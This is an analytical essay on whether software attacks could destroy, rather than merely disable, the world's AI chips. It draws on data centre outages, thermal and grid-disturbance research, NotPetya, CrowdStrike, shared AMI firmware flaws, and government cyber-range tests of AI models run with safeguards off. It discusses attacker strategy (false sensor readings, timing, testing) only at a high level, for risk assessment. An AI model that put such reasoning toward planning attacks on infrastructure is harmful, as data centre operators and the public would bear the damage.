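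CyrusOne blamed human error. According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded. CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and caused several chillers to fail. In an email quoted in TechRepublic's *Global Futures Reopen After CME Suffers Data Center Cooling Failure*, CyrusOne described a "chiller plant failure affecting multiple cooling units".

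The temperature inside the data centre rose above 38 °C, according to unnamed people quoted in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The article doesn't specify where in the building this was measured. Many servers are limited to intake air of about 35 °C. A temperature of 38 °C is above that limit, but far below the point at which a processor's built-in protection starts. NVIDIA's newest AI servers can run at 45 °C, according to Euro.cz's *Vedra, z nichž se potí i datová centra*, though that figure may refer to the cooling liquid.

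CME halted its markets at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time on 27 November, Thanksgiving. *Nasdaq, Dow futures resume trade after CME outage* (Singh and Cherian, 2025) reports that US share-index futures last traded at 9:44 p.m. and that Dow and Nasdaq futures were trading again by 8:30 the next morning, about ten and three-quarter hours later. Bloomberg reported a 10-hour outage, while Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage* (2025) reported more than 11 hours. One of CME's trading platforms stayed offline for most of Friday.

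The ten-hour outage might have been much shorter if CME had switched to its backup site near New York. CME didn't switch because it expected the fault to be brief. The outage also lasted as long as it did because CyrusOne needed time to restart some chillers and bring in temporary cooling.

Neither Doherty and colleagues nor Energy Connects says whether any servers were ruined. CME probably lost few or none, because it had restored all its trading systems by the end of Friday and could hardly have done so if it had needed to replace a large share of its servers. CyrusOne later added backup cooling capacity, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025).

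An attack could turn out worse than this accident. Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. Central time on 27 November, more than 16 hours before trading stopped. An attacker might hide the problem by showing the building's operators false readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. That would delay the repair, but the servers have their own temperature sensors and would still slow down or switch off. CME's trading servers probably gave off less heat per rack than AI servers do, so an AI data centre might have had less time before it overheated.

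Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a similar failure in northern Virginia in May 2026. AWS blamed rising temperatures in a single data centre and moved most of its customers' traffic elsewhere, according to CNA's *Amazon reports cloud outage at North Virginia data center*. AWS needed extra cooling to restart the remaining systems safely, and getting it took longer than expected. Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures* quotes AWS as saying the extra cooling would let it "recover the remaining affected hardware". AWS evidently expected most of the machines to work again once they were cool, but it made that statement before it had finished restarting them.

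### When servers shut down too late

On 4 September 2018, lightning in Texas caused surges on the grid, and part of a Microsoft data centre near San Antonio switched to its generators. The surges also shut down the cooling, despite the suppressors meant to prevent this, so the servers had power but no way to get rid of their heat.

According to DataCenterNews, the data centre kept running until the temperature passed the safe limit and an automatic shutdown began. Microsoft (2018) describes this as a "structured power down process" to protect data and hardware. But Microsoft found that temperatures rose so quickly in places that "some hardware was damaged before it could shut down" (quoted in GeekWire). The losses included a "significant number" of storage servers and a few network devices and power units.

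Microsoft's engineers chose to save the data at the site instead of switching customers to another data centre, which might have lost some of it. Restoring every service took more than 24 hours.

It isn't clear why storage servers suffered most. Hard drives tolerate less heat than processors, and a storage server needs time to finish writing its data before it shuts down. Cutting the power immediately protects the hardware better but may lose data, so operators have to judge when to do it.

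The Texas accident is the best evidence that a cooling failure can destroy equipment even where automatic shutdown exists and nobody has tampered with it. It is much weaker evidence about GPUs, because Microsoft's list of damaged equipment doesn't mention them and a GPU can reduce its own heat within moments, whereas a hard drive in a hot room can do little to cool itself.

### Heating a data centre from inside

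An attacker could also overload the cooling system with heat instead of tampering with it. Gao, Xu and colleagues called this a "thermal attack" in *Reduced Cooling Redundancy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018. Their attacker was an ordinary cloud customer who ran demanding programs on rented servers, without breaking into anything.

They tested one real server, an air-cooled machine with Intel processors and no GPUs, in a room at about 21 °C. The air leaving it was at about 30 °C when the server was idle and reached 39 °C under the heaviest load. Nothing broke. To estimate the effect on the server's life, they put the temperatures into standard models of how hardware fails. For disks, the model was

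λ = A × e^(−Eₐ/kT)

where λ is the failure rate, T the temperature above absolute zero, k a physical constant, and A and Eₐ numbers that depend on the device. With a typical Eₐ of 0.7 electronvolts, going from 60 °C to 70 °C roughly doubles the failure rate.

In their models, a single malicious customer sharing a server could cut the server's expected life by almost half. When 30 of the 40 servers in a rack ran hot, the average expected life of the rack fell to 75 per cent of normal. Both figures assume that the heat continues.

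A short episode of overheating does much less damage. Gao and colleagues took ten years, or about 87,600 hours, as a server's normal expected life. Ten hours at double the normal failure rate used up an extra ten hours of that life. Even at a hundred times the normal rate, ten hours would use up just over 1 per cent of it. So an attacker who wanted to wear servers out with heat would have to keep them hot for months. Gao and colleagues warn that repeated heating and cooling may do more harm than steady heat.

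They then simulated a room of 1,280 servers. An attack on 20 of them raised the cooling bill by between 5 and 20 per cent on average, and an attack on 50 raised it by up to 58 per cent. In one run the air conditioners lowered their supply air from 20 °C to 16 °C, their minimum, and still couldn't keep up. Ten servers, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, then shut down "to avoid hardware damage", and within minutes the air conditioners could reduce their cooling again.

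The attack depended on the cooling system having little spare capacity. Companies had been running their data centres warmer to save electricity and fitting in more servers than the cooling could handle if they all ran hard at once. Gao and colleagues found that spreading the hottest jobs around the room kept the temperature below the limit in their test. The attack would probably add less heat in a data centre that trains AI models, because the GPUs there often run near full power for weeks and the operator has to provide cooling for that.

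### Disturbing the power supply

Ji and colleagues studied an attack in which a cloud customer makes many GPUs raise and lower their power draw together. They measured rapid power swings in individual GPUs, including NVIDIA's A100 and V100 data-centre models. Then they simulated 1,000 GPUs, modelled on a consumer card, on a one-megawatt local grid that also supplied homes and other users.

Much of the simulated grid's power came from solar panels. Traditional power stations have heavy spinning generators that resist sudden changes, but solar panels feed the grid through electronic converters, which can amplify certain disturbances. In the worst case, when 90 per cent of the power came from such sources, the unwanted frequencies in the current reached 46.8 per cent of the strength of the main frequency, and the disturbance grew over time.

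The main predicted effect on the computers is a loss of power. Protective relays disconnect a circuit that carries too much current, and Ji and colleagues calculate that one could trip in about two seconds if the current doubled. The GPUs would stop and their jobs would fail. The distorted current would also heat the power equipment about 18 per cent more than normal and make it age faster. Nothing in the results suggests that GPUs would burn out.

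Even the predicted outage depends on assumptions that favour the attacker. In the simulation, all 1,000 GPUs changed their power draw at exactly the same time, and Ji and colleagues admit that achieving this "is still a challenge". The printed formula for the GPUs' combined power also gives negative values for part of each cycle, although a GPU can't send power back to the grid. Unless another part of the model corrects for this, the simulation overstates the disturbance.

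A physical test used six GPUs on a small grid of about eight kilowatts. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest fluctuation, but the UPS turned part of it into slower disturbances that reached the grid. The test confirmed that GPUs can disturb the equipment upstream of them, but it did not show that they can bring down a grid. In a separate simulation of a European transmission network, a disturbance equal to two per cent of the load led to the loss of about 81 per cent of the load. A blackout on that scale would be catastrophic, but most of the GPUs would be switched off and undamaged. Ji and colleagues recommend using batteries and other energy storage to smooth the GPUs' demand before it reaches the grid.

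### Would the damage reach the GPUs?

Building equipment is a more plausible target for physical damage than a GPU. Chillers and generators have heavy, fast-moving parts, and industrial controllers often run these machines. In the Aurora test, engineers wrecked a diesel generator about the size of those that large data centres keep for backup. At CME's data centre, repairs made in good faith caused several chillers to fail. An attack could therefore destroy millions of dollars' worth of equipment without harming any GPUs, and the data centre would stay closed until the operator repaired the equipment or found a temporary substitute.

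The heat or the surge would have to get past protection in each server to ruin the GPUs as well. Controlling the chillers doesn't give an attacker control of the servers' firmware. The room's shutdown system, the server and the GPU itself could each cut the power before the GPU is ruined.

Some GPUs might still be lost, because a cooling failure tests the overheating protection of every machine in the room on the same day. If that protection were faulty in one GPU out of a hundred, a hall with 10,000 GPUs could lose about 100. Nobody has published the real fault rate for AI servers, and the storage servers in Texas suggest that the rate is above zero for at least some kinds of equipment.

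Fire is the exception, because it can destroy a server that has already switched itself off. In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centres in Strasbourg. The fire is not known to have been a cyberattack, but it shows that a fault in a building can destroy thousands of servers regardless of their built-in protection. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* reports a rising number of incidents, though the number of data centres has also grown. Whether software could start such a fire depends on the electrical and battery protection in each building, and on how much of that protection works without a computer.

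## Why is destroying hardware at scale so much harder than disabling it?

An attack on one data centre's cooling can at worst ruin the machines in that building. The world's GPUs are spread over many buildings, with different owners, boards and firmware. To destroy most of them, an attacker would need software that could get into all those places and break each kind of machine.

Software has disabled computers on a very large scale several times, and one faulty update stopped 8.5 million of them. No attacker is known to have physically destroyed nearly as many. Much of the difference is that any one of many possible faults is enough to disable a machine, while destroying it requires several conditions to all be met.

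### Three cases of mass disabling

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to at least 64 countries. The attackers had broken into the company that makes M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government, and hidden a backdoor in the program's updates. The American drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that fetched those updates automatically. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey's Appellate Division in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes, and more than 40,000 in total.

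NotPetya disabled machines by encrypting their data. It displayed a ransom demand, but most victims had no way to recover their files. The chairman of the shipping company Maersk said it had to reinstall the software on 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, according to SecurityWeek. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) puts Maersk's loss at $300 million.

By the standard used here, NotPetya disabled Merck's computers rather than destroying them. The court wrote that the attack had "damaged" thousands of them, but under Merck's insurance policies, corrupted data and software counted as physical damage. The opinion describes encrypted files, not burned-out parts.

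The largest case was an accident. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update to the program that guards its customers' computers, and Windows machines around the world crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the repair was to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete one file.

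CrowdStrike already had privileged access to all those computers, which an attacker would have had to gain. But disabling them required no knowledge of their hardware. The same bad file stopped laptops, airport displays and servers, whatever processor or motherboard they contained, because they all ran Windows and CrowdStrike's program.

In March 2026, attackers wiped devices at Stryker, a medical technology company in Michigan. They did it through Microsoft Intune, a service that lets a company manage its employees' computers and phones from one place. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they wiped tens of thousands of devices and used no malware.

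The exact number is disputed. Cybersecurity Dive reports "thousands" of devices, while SlashID (2026), a security company, cites press reports in which one unnamed source put it at nearly 80,000. Handala, the group that claimed responsibility, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, according to MassDevice (2026). Handala had an incentive to exaggerate, so tens of thousands is the safest estimate.

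The attack interrupted Stryker's manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and customers had to place orders through sales representatives. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) says that none of its products were affected. By 9 April, 29 days after the attack, the company said it was fully operational again.

Intune can erase devices because its customers need to erase lost laptops and former employees' phones. An attacker who wants to disable computers can often use a function like this, which engineers have already built, tested and connected to every machine. Management software doesn't offer a command that burns out a processor, because no owner needs one. To destroy hardware, an attacker has to find a control that does harm outside its intended range, as Chen and Oswald did with a voltage regulator, and work out separately how to misuse it.

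### What a destructive attack needs

To disable a server, an attacker needs access to it and a way to take away any one of the many things it can't run without, such as its operating system, firmware or network settings. If one of these is well protected, another may not be. In Poland the attackers needed a separate method for each make of device, but most of the methods were simple.

Destroying a server, like disabling it, requires access, but often at a deeper level, because an ordinary user's program can't normally change voltages. The attacker also needs a method that works on the server's design class, a group of machines whose boards, regulators and firmware are similar enough for one method to damage them all. The commands that destroyed Xeons on a Supermicro board did not work on an ASRock one. Finally, every protection limit has to fail. If a regulator accepts a dangerous setting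 but a separate circuit cuts the power in time, the server stops, and a technician may have it running again the same day.

A failed attempt to destroy hardware therefore often disables it instead. Since failed attempts to disable hardware never destroy it, this alone would make disabled machines more common than destroyed ones, even if attackers attempted both equally often.

#### Testing

An attacker can test a wiper on a few cheap computers and restore them afterwards. Each successful test of a destructive method destroys a machine, and developing a reliable method takes many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that a method works on at least 95 per cent of a design class, an attacker would need 59 successes in a row.

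At 25,000 dollars each, 59 GPUs cost about 1.5 million dollars, plus the cost of the servers around them. That might deter a criminal gang, but not a government. The work is probably a bigger obstacle than the money, since the attacker first needs engineers who understand each design class well enough to come up with something to test, and then has to repeat the tests for every class.

An attacker who skips the tests saves money but doesn't know whether the method will work. If it fails in use, the victims learn which control the attacker was trying to misuse, and the manufacturer can secure that control.

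#### Timing

A destructive attack also has to finish before the owners disconnect their machines. Malware can spread faster than people can react. Within five minutes, NotPetya had infected about half of the Merck machines it would ever reach. The laboratory attack on the Xeons took only seconds per machine, so a similar method might finish in time, but one that wears chips out over months would not.

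The attacker could instead install the software quietly everywhere and set it to act at the same moment. The attackers behind NotPetya did something like this on a small scale. They were inside M.E.Doc's systems before 14 April 2017 and released the malware on 27 June, more than ten weeks later. But they had to stay hidden mainly at one software company and on the servers that ran its program. Hiding altered firmware on hundreds of thousands of servers, at companies with their own security teams, would be much harder, and a discovery at one company would warn the others.

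Disconnecting hardware works much better against destruction than against disabling. If an owner sees GPUs failing in one hall and switches off the other halls, the GPUs in those halls survive, but they do no work until the owner is confident enough to switch them on again. The shutdown therefore partly achieves the goal of an attacker who only wanted to stop the work.

#### Machines in storage

Software can't harm a GPU that has no power. Spare parts on a shelf, servers still in their crates and chips on their way from the factory would survive an attack on the machines in use, unless somebody had tampered with them beforehand.

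Nobody publishes how many GPUs have been delivered but not yet used, but the number may be large because the industry is growing so fast. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts chips that have reached their buyers and notes that they may take more time to come online. If, for illustration, the stock doubled every year and each chip waited two months between delivery and first use, about 11 per cent of all delivered chips would be waiting at any moment, and they would be the newest and fastest ones.

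An attacker who only disables machines doesn't reach stored equipment either, but this matters less because the owner would rather repair the disabled servers than replace them.

### A simple model

The requirements can be put into a formula. Within one design class, the share of machines destroyed is

D = r × m × p

where r is the share of the class that the attack reaches, m is the share of those machines on which the method works, and p is the share of the remaining ones whose protections fail. All three are numbers between 0 and 1, so each of them can only reduce the total. Machines in storage count as not reached.

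The product falls quickly even when each factor looks good:

| Value of each of the three factors | Share of the class destroyed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 96.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% |

To destroy 90 per cent of a design class, an attacker needs the three factors to average about 96.5 per cent each. None can fall below 90 per cent, however high the other two are. If 15 per cent of the machines are in storage or switched off for maintenance, the attacker can't destroy 90 per cent.

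For the world as a whole, each class counts in proportion to its share of the stock, s:

T = s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + s₃D₃ + …

In an invented example, one class of hardware makes up 30 per cent of the world's stock. An attack reaches half of that class, the method works on 60 per cent of the machines it reaches, and the protections fail on half of those. The attack destroys 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, of the class, which is 4.5 per cent of the world's stock.

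Such a result would be a failure for anyone who wanted to stop AI development everywhere, but it would still be by far the most destructive cyberattack on computers in history. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 equivalent is the amount of computing one NVIDIA H100 can do on paper. Replacing 4.5 per cent of those 15 million, or 675,000 H100s, would cost about 17 billion dollars at 25,000 dollars each.

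The same class is much easier to disable. In another invented example, the attacker still reaches only half the machines but has three ways to stop them, each of which works on 60 per cent, independently of the others. All three fail on only 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, of the machines reached, so the attack stops about 94 per cent of them and 47 per cent of the whole class, three times the share it destroyed in the previous example. The share is higher because the attacker needs only one method to work to disable a machine, but has to defeat every protection to destroy it.

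#### Where the model can mislead

The formula is exact only if each factor is measured among the machines that remain after the previous one. Estimating the three factors separately and multiplying them may give too low a figure, because the machines that are easiest to reach are often badly maintained in other ways. Suppose that half the machines in a class are neglected, and the attack reaches 80 per cent of these and defeats the protections on 80 per cent of the ones it reaches. For the well-kept half, both figures are 20 per cent. Each factor averages 50 per cent over the class, so multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent, but the share of machines that meet both conditions is actually 34 per cent.

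Figures like 50 or 60 per cent have a more serious problem. The machines in a design class are alike by definition, so a method that defeats the protections on one will probably defeat them on most of the others. Chen and Oswald succeeded on both processors they tried on one Supermicro board but failed on a newer board. A value of 0.5 for p may therefore mean an even chance of destroying nearly every machine reached or almost none. The average loss is the same as if the attack destroyed half the machines every time, but the risk to the owner is quite different.

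This makes 96.5 per cent more plausible, at least for m and p, since a well-tested method against a truly uniform class might achieve it. The share reached is harder to raise because it depends on how each owner has set up its network, which varies even among owners with the same machines. The CrowdStrike update affected less than one per cent of Windows machines, despite their shared operating system.

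### How varied is the world's stock of AI chips?

The model also depends heavily on the number of design classes and the size of the largest ones. A single method could in principle do most of the damage if one class held nearly all the hardware, but an attacker would need a hundred methods if the hardware were split equally among a hundred classes.

NVIDIA is by far the largest maker of AI chips, with about 70 per cent of the market according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Most of the competition comes from the large cloud companies, which now design chips for their own use. Tom's Hardware reports a projection that servers with these custom chips will make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of custom chips should grow by 44.6 per cent that year, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPUs sold on the open market. If these figures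 use the same basis, the custom share was around 24 per cent in 2025, so the mix of chips is becoming more varied.

Market share measures current purchases and is only a rough guide to what customers already own. Epoch AI's estimates of the stock cover chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It is most confident about NVIDIA, which has disclosed some of its sales, and least confident about Amazon. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but it thinks they make little difference because most of the stock is new.

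The share of chips an attack destroys can differ from the share of computing power it destroys. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so destroying one removes more computing power. An attack that destroyed half of all AI chips, but mostly old ones, would leave well over half of the computing power.

Suppose that every NVIDIA chip belonged to one design class, that this class made up 70 per cent of a stock of 15 million H100 equivalents, and that the attack destroyed all of it. These assumptions favour the attacker, but they would still leave 4.5 million H100 equivalents, enough for 45 clusters of 100,000 each.

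NVIDIA's products fall into many classes. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, but by January 2026 it brought in less than ten per cent of NVIDIA's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in more than half. Each generation has its own boards and power supply, and several server makers build machines around the same GPU. A method developed for the H100 would have had a large pool of potential targets for about two years, after which the pool would have shrunk.

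The number of classes is not public. It depends on which parts different servers share. If two makers use the same regulator or management software, their machines may belong to one class for an attacker's purposes.

### The case against a "Stuxnet for GPUs"

In 2022 an anonymous LessWrong commenter presented much of this argument in a few paragraphs under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a post that criticises plans to stop all other AGI projects with a pivotal act. The commenter considered various proposed acts, including malware that would do to GPUs what Stuxnet did to centrifuges, and argued that none would work reliably.

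The commenter points out that some AI projects may be on networks with no connection to the internet, and the attacker would have to find a way into each. The attacker must also choose when the malware acts. If it acts at once, it will alert other targets while it is still spreading. If it waits for an order, some copies will never receive one. If it waits until someone uses the GPU heavily, the first victims will complain online that their cards have melted, and everyone else will take precautions.

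The variety of operating systems is another obstacle. Linux exists in many versions, and there are Windows and macOS as well, so the commenter expects the attacker to need hundreds of exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a particular flaw. The malware would then have to break the hardware, which the commenter thinks is much harder with a GPU than with a centrifuge. Some graphics cards broke while running *New World*, but the commenter points out that nearly all other cards would need a different exploit. Companies also keep spare computers and components that the malware could never reach.

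The argument ends with a comparison to Stuxnet, which probably took two governments to build. Stuxnet had one target, and its creators knew that target in detail, but the commenter estimates that it destroyed perhaps ten per cent of Iran's centrifuges.

Most of the commenter's argument is sound. The point about spare stock is correct, and the industry's faster growth since 2022 has, if anything, strengthened it. The commenter is also right that variety limits a destructive attack, but the variety that matters is in boards, regulators and firmware rather than operating systems. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update ran only on Windows and still stopped a huge number of machines, and most AI servers run Linux. Experiments on server processors, published the following year, support the commenter's point about variety.

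The bad soldering on the *New World* cards is a manufacturing defect that varies from one unit to the next, so the cards are a weaker example than the commenter assumes. A mistake in a board's design, like the missing voltage limit on the Supermicro board, is present in every unit, so an attacker who found such a mistake could use the same exploit on all of them.

The dilemma over timing is real, but the attackers behind NotPetya partly escaped it. They hid their access in a trusted program for weeks, and then the malware spread so fast that complaints from the first victims could hardly have helped the others. Stuxnet's ten per cent doesn't establish an upper limit for such weapons, because its creators may not have been trying to break every centrifuge.

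Malware can be expensive even when it doesn't physically break anything. It cost Maersk $300 million, and MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the attack on Stryker had a material effect on the company's first-quarter results. The commenter also regards such malware as a minor setback, and a few weeks' delay is indeed very little if the goal is to stop AI development for good.

### All the world's GPUs, or one rival's

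The commenter considers the attack a failure if even one competitor survives with enough GPUs. This follows from the goal. If any developer could build an AI that destroys the world, an attack that leaves 4.5 million H100 equivalents working hasn't removed the danger. Another reader, in the discussion under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, wondered what the developers would do even after a complete success, since every government on Earth would then consider them an enemy.

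With the same goal, the 2024 post *Pivotal Acts are easier than Alignment?* proposed a virus to disable all GPUs. Disabling each GPU would be easier than destroying it, but the virus would still have to reach all of them, including those in storage when their owners plug them in. It would also have to keep them disabled while engineers everywhere worked on a repair.

A government that wants to slow down one rival needs to destroy far less hardware. If the rival owns ten per cent of the world's computing power, an attack that destroys half of that removes only five per cent of the world's stock, but the rival may have to give up a training run or postpone it until new chips arrive. The attack may therefore be worth its cost to the attacker, even though it fails by the commenter's standard.

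Variety also protects a single owner less than it protects the world, because a company tends to buy machines in large batches and may depend heavily on any chips it designs itself. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPU chips. A large stock of one chip family, run by one operator, could contain only a few design classes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes data that break down the largest owners' holdings by chip model, but the data don't show which boards or regulators the machines use.

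A uniform stock of custom chips also has an advantage for its owner. Outsiders can't easily get a chip that its designer keeps in its own data centres, and without samples they can't study the board or test a method on it. That protection will weaken if the chips go on general sale. Epoch AI expects Google to sell TPUs to outside customers such as the AI company Anthropic in 2026.

An attacker targeting one rival also has to keep the weapon from hitting everyone else, including its own side. NotPetya failed to do this. The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* blamed the Russian military for it and called it part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, but the malware also infected large Russian companies, including the country's biggest oil producer. Those companies could at least reinstall their software. A government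 that released self-spreading malware capable of ruining GPUs would risk its own, because it probably buys many of them from the same manufacturer as its rival. It could restrict the malware to machines identified as the rival's, as Stuxnet's creators did with frequency converters, but it would then need detailed knowledge of those machines, and any that the malware failed to identify would be left undamaged.

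## Could shared components or more capable AI attackers change that?

Variety protects the world's AI hardware only where the machines differ, and servers from different brands often share components. Competing server makers often use the same company's software in their management controllers. NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, also sells server makers finished eight-GPU boards, so two companies' servers can contain the same board, which is their most expensive part. Meanwhile, AI models have become much better at breaking into computer networks.

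Shared components and more capable AI attackers both make it easier to disable many machines at once. They help less with destroying machines, because an attacker who gains access still needs a way to damage the hardware and still has to get past the limits built into the board.

### One supplier behind many makers

AMI, formerly American Megatrends, writes firmware that other companies put in their computers. Its MegaRAC software runs the management controllers in millions of devices from companies including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Huawei and NVIDIA, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*.

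In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in this software, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker take over a management controller without a password. NetApp (2025), a storage company, rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. SecurityWeek lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as the makers of servers confirmed to be vulnerable. The Hacker News (2025) names HPE's Cray XD670, an eight-GPU machine for AI work, among the vulnerable models.

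Only certain versions of AMI's MegaRAC software had the flaw, so it did not affect every company that uses it. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMI MegaRAC SPx CVE-2024-54085*, a notice from a German server maker, says that Supermicro-based systems were not vulnerable. Chen and Oswald had destroyed their two Xeons on a Supermicro board, so the best-known shared flaw did not affect the only make of server on which anyone has publicly burned out processors.

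Supermicro still depends on AMI for start-up firmware for the host processor. Supermicro's *AMI Security Advisory AMI-SA-2025003, March 2025* (2025) describes a separate flaw in that firmware and lists three of Supermicro's boards for AMD processors as affected. An attacker could use this flaw only if they already had access to the machine.

A leak from a shared supplier can also put many manufacturers' servers at risk at once. Bull's *AMI MegaRAC BMC Multiple Vulnerabilities* recounts that in August 2022 Eclypsium learned of files online that appeared to be AMI's intellectual property. Eclypsium's researchers began looking for flaws because criminals might have the same files. By December they had reported three, and Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP White Vulnerability Bulletins* (2022) was warning hospitals about servers from many manufacturers.

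### Has the AMI flaw damaged any hardware?

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* lists physical damage among the possible results of the AMI flaw, through "over-voltage commands that can permanently brick hardware". The experiment on the Xeons makes this plausible for some servers, but Eclypsium doesn't describe a test in which exploiting the flaw burned out a part, and it sells protection against such attacks. Whether the voltage regulator would accept an over-voltage command depends largely on the server maker's board, regardless of who wrote the controller's software.

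On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. According to Eclypsium, it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue. Federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to the US government's vulnerability database, which NIST maintains.

CISA cites "evidence of active exploitation" but does not mention damage. BeyondMachines noted at the time that there was no public information on who was using the flaw, how, or on what scale. Nobody has publicly reported an attacker using it to physically damage a server. The lack of reports is weak evidence about what is possible, because an intruder who wants to spy on a company would want to keep its servers running.

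Eclypsium's other warning depends on fewer assumptions. It told SecurityWeek that attackers could force all the servers on one management network to restart repeatedly, and that the operators could not stop the restarts. The downtime could last until someone set the machines up again. This would seriously disrupt a data centre but would not destroy its GPUs.

### Why shared parts make the worst case worse

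As an invented example, suppose that ten makers each supply a tenth of the world's servers, and that each has a ten per cent chance per year of a flaw that exposes all its machines. On average, ten per cent of servers are exposed each year, whether or not the makers share components. But the chance that most servers are exposed in the same year depends almost entirely on whether they do.

| Makers that share the component where the flaw may occur | Average share exposed | Chance that at least half are exposed | Chance that all are exposed |
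|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.16% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five | 10% | 10% | 1 in a million |
| All ten | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If five of the ten makers buy from the same supplier, the chance of exposing half the world's servers rises about sixtyfold. Treating the makers as independent gives the right average exposure but badly underestimates the chance of the worst case.

Shared components are the best objection to the argument that large-scale destruction is implausible. They do make large-scale disabling more plausible. The AMI flaw meant that one attack could reach machines from several makers, but it doesn't establish that the same method would physically damage all their boards.

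Different server makers sometimes use the same GPU board too, and any weakness in its design is then present in all their servers. The same would be true of a voltage regulator that several makers buy from one company. Shared parts make the worst case worse than a calculation that treats the makers as independent would suggest, but nobody outside the industry can say by how much, because no public source shows how many AI servers have such parts in common.

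Updates also connect machines that have different owners, as CrowdStrike's did, and a signature check doesn't stop a mistake by the manufacturer.

Firmware updates usually spread far more slowly than CrowdStrike's update did. AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025, but each server maker then had to adapt it and pass it on, and Eclypsium said that installing it meant taking servers out of service. CISA reported that attackers were using the flaw 106 days after AMI's release. NetApp added fixed versions for four products to its notice on 30 July, and had decided in May not to fix four others. Such delays leave old flaws open for months, but they would also give owners some time to notice a bad update before it reached every machine.

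### AI models and simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks without human help, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. Its results changed greatly during 2026.

| Date | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | "The Last Ones", a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it |
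| April | "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system | Mythos Preview failed |
| May | Both of the above | A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 |
| December | "Zero Energy", a company network with strong defences | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI the GPT models. The company network in "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps to get through and the industrial network takes seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In May, AISI still described both networks as small and undefended, and the models started with a foothold inside.

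The December test was harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that this network had stronger security and that the testers had not planted any way in, so the models had to find their own route to administrative control of the Windows machines in the fictional company's research department. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

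AISI listed many caveats, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards, which remain on in the versions sold to the public. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders, and one of Windows' own defences was off for technical reasons. A set-up mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

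Even with those caveats, models went from a first success on a weakly defended network to repeated success on a hardened one in eight months. An attacker who wants to reach many differently configured data centres needs this kind of persistence and problem-solving. But "Zero Energy" ended once the model had administrative control, so it did not test whether the model could go on to damage hardware.

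### AI models and industrial equipment

Of AISI's tests, "Cooling Tower" is the closest to an attack on the systems that cool a data centre. When Mythos Preview failed it in April, AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, a newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, which supports that caution. That success rate is still far from reliable, and the plant was simulated.

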